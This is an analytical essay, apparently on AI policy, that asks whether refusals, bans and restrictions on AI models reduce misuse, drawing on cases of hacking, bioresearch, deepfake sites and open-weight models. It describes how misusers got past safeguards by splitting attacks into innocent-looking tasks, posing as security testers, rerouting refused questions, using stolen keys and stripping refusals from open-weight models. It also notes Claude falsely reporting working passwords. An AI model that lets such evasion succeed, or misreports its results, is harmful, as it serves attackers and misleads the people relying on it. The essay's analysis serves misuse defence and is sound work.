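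The threat could still have some effect, because the prospect of a serious delay may be enough to make a government hold back from a race. Gigawatt datacentres are hard to hide, and a country that lost several would need years to replace them if it couldn't buy enough advanced chips. But an outside government can learn from the sites only how much computing power a rival has, not what the rival has learned to do with it. If the decisive progress came from AI systems improving their successors on existing chips, as Amodei says has begun to happen, an outside government might not notice until it was too late for a threat to work.

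## Does restricting one model or service reduce misuse?

The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, monitor its users, ban them, and report what it finds to the police or the victims. Only refusal is possible when someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model.

Anthropic used these powers against a hacking group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, such as searching networks for weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

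Refusals failed in this case because the hackers claimed to be testing their clients' defences and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Monitoring worked better, and Anthropic detected the hackers in mid-September 2025 because their activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them and warned the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

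By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets, and they seem to have passed their access on to other teams. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a company's network, so the warnings may have done more good than the bans. No AI company could have sent those warnings if the group had run an open-weight model on its own chips.

The bans closed one group's accounts, but Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so it couldn't tell whether the group carried on with another model. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the same technique had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, so the bans had not stopped others from using it.

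### Do banned users come back?

Some restrictions reduce misuse quickly. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location.

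The platform's operator returned within days and later used subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead. Before each new version went live, a test checked that these questions no longer reached Claude.

The ban therefore led the operator both to return and to use a substitute. Anthropic learned more about the platform by watching what the operator did next, much as Dutch police learned about drug sellers by keeping Hansa open. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and similar research can help develop vaccines.

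Stolen access makes bans harder to enforce. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist spent a month using Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. Blocking a key would also have cut off its real owner, whose requests were mixed with the activist's, and the activist's software could switch to another key.

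A ban can also come too late. One customer used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on a local model, so closing the account ended the programming help but did not stop the surveillance.

These cases can't show how often banned users return. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and people who gave up after a ban would not appear in this kind of report.

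The total number of bans also doesn't show whether restricting a service reduces misuse. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that an Anthropic (2026) update gave for the previous six months. But one operator can hold thousands of accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. The rise could mean more misuse, better detection or more fake accounts per user. Many of the banned users may have been in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve and wanted only ordinary help.

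### Pushing misusers towards weaker models

A restriction can leave people with much less capable models even if they keep using the same service. Another researcher in Anthropic's biology cases was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher spent several weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models on offer. Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

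Z.ai's staff also switched models to get around safeguards, according to Anthropic. They tried to collect examples of Fable 5's cyber skills to train their own model, but its safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American lab's best model, which had weaker protection. Apart from one case of unauthorised copying, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. This suggests that strong safeguards deter misuse of the best models, though these models had been available for only a few months and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

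The other three biology cases show the limits of this approach. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. In the other two, researchers got help redesigning toxins, because Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. A classifier that blocked all such work would also block research on painkillers.

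Users can also still get around refusals by dividing a project into innocent-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building spying software, but it refused less consistently when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. That would also suit its business as the seller of a closed model, but the toxin cases are a good argument for it, because a filter that checks only the question can't identify the person asking.

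### Open-weight models without refusals

GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attempting a task doesn't mean succeeding at it, but SaferAI also found the model only a few months behind leading closed models in both fields.

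Better training would not have solved the problem because, as CAISI points out, users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those resist cleverly worded prompts. Doing so is now easy. Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from a Meta model in less than ten minutes without special hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Removing safeguards used to take expertise, so restrictions on open-weight models once deterred casual misusers more than they do now.

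WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the number of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026. By October, a search of the site found more than 8,000, CBS News reported. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models altered with the tool 13 million times.

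These figures measure supply better than misuse. Many altered models may be versions of the same few originals, and one person can download several. Some users want fiction or pornography, and others want to test security software. The evidence of harmful use is anecdotal because nobody can monitor a model on a private computer. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. It also describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to a removal tool.

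A developer can take the loss of safeguards into account before publishing a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared this version with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, and it was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

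That was a sensible test of marginal risk, but the result is weak evidence about later models. A year later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which was higher than Fable 5's score. A similar comparison today would have much more capable open-weight models as its baseline.

### Does access to a model limit harm?

Restricting a model prevents harm only if the model supplies something the misuser lacks and can't easily get elsewhere. For a biological weapon, that might be information or laboratory skill.

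In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial compared full access to AI models with no access.

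The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79,

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

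Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

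The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was small. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

Lack of access to a model was therefore not the main obstacle for these beginners. That may have changed, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025. Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that the evidence for its current models is no longer certain. We can also learn little from the trial about trained virologists, who already have the skills the students lacked and might gain more from a model's help with planning.

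Different kinds of misuse are limited by different factors. In September 2026 Anthropic described a French advertising agency that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Most of the content Anthropic identified attracted little response from real people. The operations it found with the largest audiences relied on state radio and television. These propagandists needed distribution more than text, so losing a model would do little to hinder some of them.

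Hackers depend more on AI now that a model can do much of their work. One member of a criminal group used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking data from about 200 companies by breaking into a software supplier they shared. But the hacking group GTG-1002 still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported having working passwords when it didn't. If hackers had to switch to a weaker model, it would probably make more of these mistakes, and they would spend longer checking its results.

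### Closing a deepfake site

The closure of MrDeepfakes is one of the few cases in which researchers have measured how AI misuse changed after a central service disappeared. The site, founded in 2018, hosted sexual videos made by using AI to add people's faces without their consent. People also used its forums to buy videos and exchange advice on making them. By November 2023 it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

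Most of the targets on MrDeepFakes were famous women, though the site also hosted videos of private individuals. Its rules limited targets to well-known celebrities, but Han, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* that the site did little to enforce them.

MrDeepfakes closed on 4 May 2025 and posted a notice that it would not reopen. CBS News noted that Congress had passed the Take It Down Act days earlier. The act makes it a federal crime to post sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes.

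*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other forums where people share sexual images. It compared their deepfake sections with a weighted combination of sections for other pornography, which the new law and the closure should have affected less. After the two events, people shared and requested more deepfakes on these forums, and some forums gained new contributors.

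This is fairly good evidence of displacement, but it doesn't show that the total number of deepfakes rose. If MrDeepfakes had 1,000 posts a month and the other forums together gained 300 after it closed, the total would have fallen by 700, even if every surviving forum grew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also treat the law and the closure as a single event because they came too close together to separate their effects. Publicity about both may have brought new people to the forums.

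Casual use of "nudifier" sites, which produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, shows no lasting fall since MrDeepfakes closed. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, just before the closure, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. One of the best-known sites, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, over twice its earlier monthly average. There was little reason to expect a fall, because the closure removed a place to share images but left the tools available.

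Restricting advertising might reach more potential users. 404 Media reported that researchers counted 410,592 mentions of such tools between June 2020 and July 2025. More than 70% were on X, and many came from automated accounts. When HackForums banned advertisements for booters, denial-of-service attacks fell for longer than after any of the closures in the same study. X could try a similar ban, but the effect is hard to predict because many of the posts there may never have reached a real customer.

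US authorities have since closed other deepfake sites under the new law, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites*. Even if the trade continues, closing a site can help the people whose images it held, because viewers have to find another copy.

There is less evidence about removing models from hosting sites. Hugging Face could delete the thousands of models whose refusals have been removed, which would make them harder for a casual user to find. But the developer of the tool that removes refusals told WXXI News that he was already working to keep the tool available if hosting sites took such models down. GitHub allows software that people could use to develop malware because security researchers learn from it. If a rule applied only to Hugging Face, people could therefore still use the tool to make new copies.

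### What restrictions cost defenders

CBS News reported that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate its July 2026 break-in because Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified the work as an attack. Defenders analysing malicious software ask many of the same questions as criminals trying to build it. Stricter refusals will therefore hinder some defenders unless the service has verified their identity.

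The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers' and that public access lets more people find and fix flaws.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days later Dario Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed to him "at least as likely". Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

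Hugging Face's experience supports part of the letter by showing that a defender can urgently need a model that won't refuse, but it doesn't show that the whole public needs the same model. Restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing help companies that sign up in advance. They are less useful to a small firm that first learns about them during a break-in, or to one that can't send confidential evidence to an outside service.

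Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to selected security partners in August 2026 and withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Patching a single serious flaw in Project Glasswing took two weeks on average, so a two-week delay left very little time for repairs. The safeguards that Z.ai improved during the delay apply only to people who use its own service or an unaltered copy of the model. The early access may have helped the selected partners, but it gave everyone else a short warning at best.

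The case for public weights depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Security researchers told WXXI News that companies using the best closed models to find and repair flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open-weight models. If so, restrictions on closed models burden defenders less if they can get approval, but those who can't have much the same tools as the attackers.

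### Casual, skilled and state-backed misusers

The effect of a restriction depends on how much the misuser needs AI and how easily he or she can replace it. As a simple illustration,

fall in harm = *d* × (1 − *s* × *r*),

where *d* is the share of the harm that would not happen without AI, *s* is the share of misusers who switch to another model and *r* is how useful that model is compared with the original. Suppose that *d* is 50% and *r* is 90%. If 40% of casual misusers switch, harm falls by 0.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 32%. If every state-backed group switches, its harm falls by only 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *s* for an AI model.

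| Misuser | Effect of refusals and bans | Main way round | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | May be enough to make the person give up | A permissive service or an altered open-weight model | Largest fall in use, but shrinking as substitutes become easier to find |
| Skilled criminal or activist | Cost time and accounts | Stolen keys, several models, smaller tasks | Delay and sometimes a weaker model |
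| State-backed group | Expose some operations and deny some access to the best models | Resellers, false identities, self-hosted models | Small fall in capability, with useful intelligence for defenders |

Most of the evidence on casual misusers comes from other kinds of online services. Seizing booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, kept many visitors away even though the number of attacks later rose again. A teenager who gets a refusal from a chatbot may likewise give up, but models altered to not refuse are now easy to find. Restrictions also help less in fields such as biology, where a casual user would probably have failed anyway.

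Skilled criminals have stronger reasons to keep trying, but a provider can still deny them its best tools. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly because it wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to that model, and none worked. But the group obtained customers' keys for models already on sale and used them to continue its attacks.

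State-backed groups can keep a substitute ready before anyone bans them. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for choosing radar and missile targets also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected it to the same software. Anthropic's ban cut off Claude but not the self-hosted model. It also meant Anthropic could no longer observe the project, whose default scenario had by then changed to 12 targets in Taiwan.
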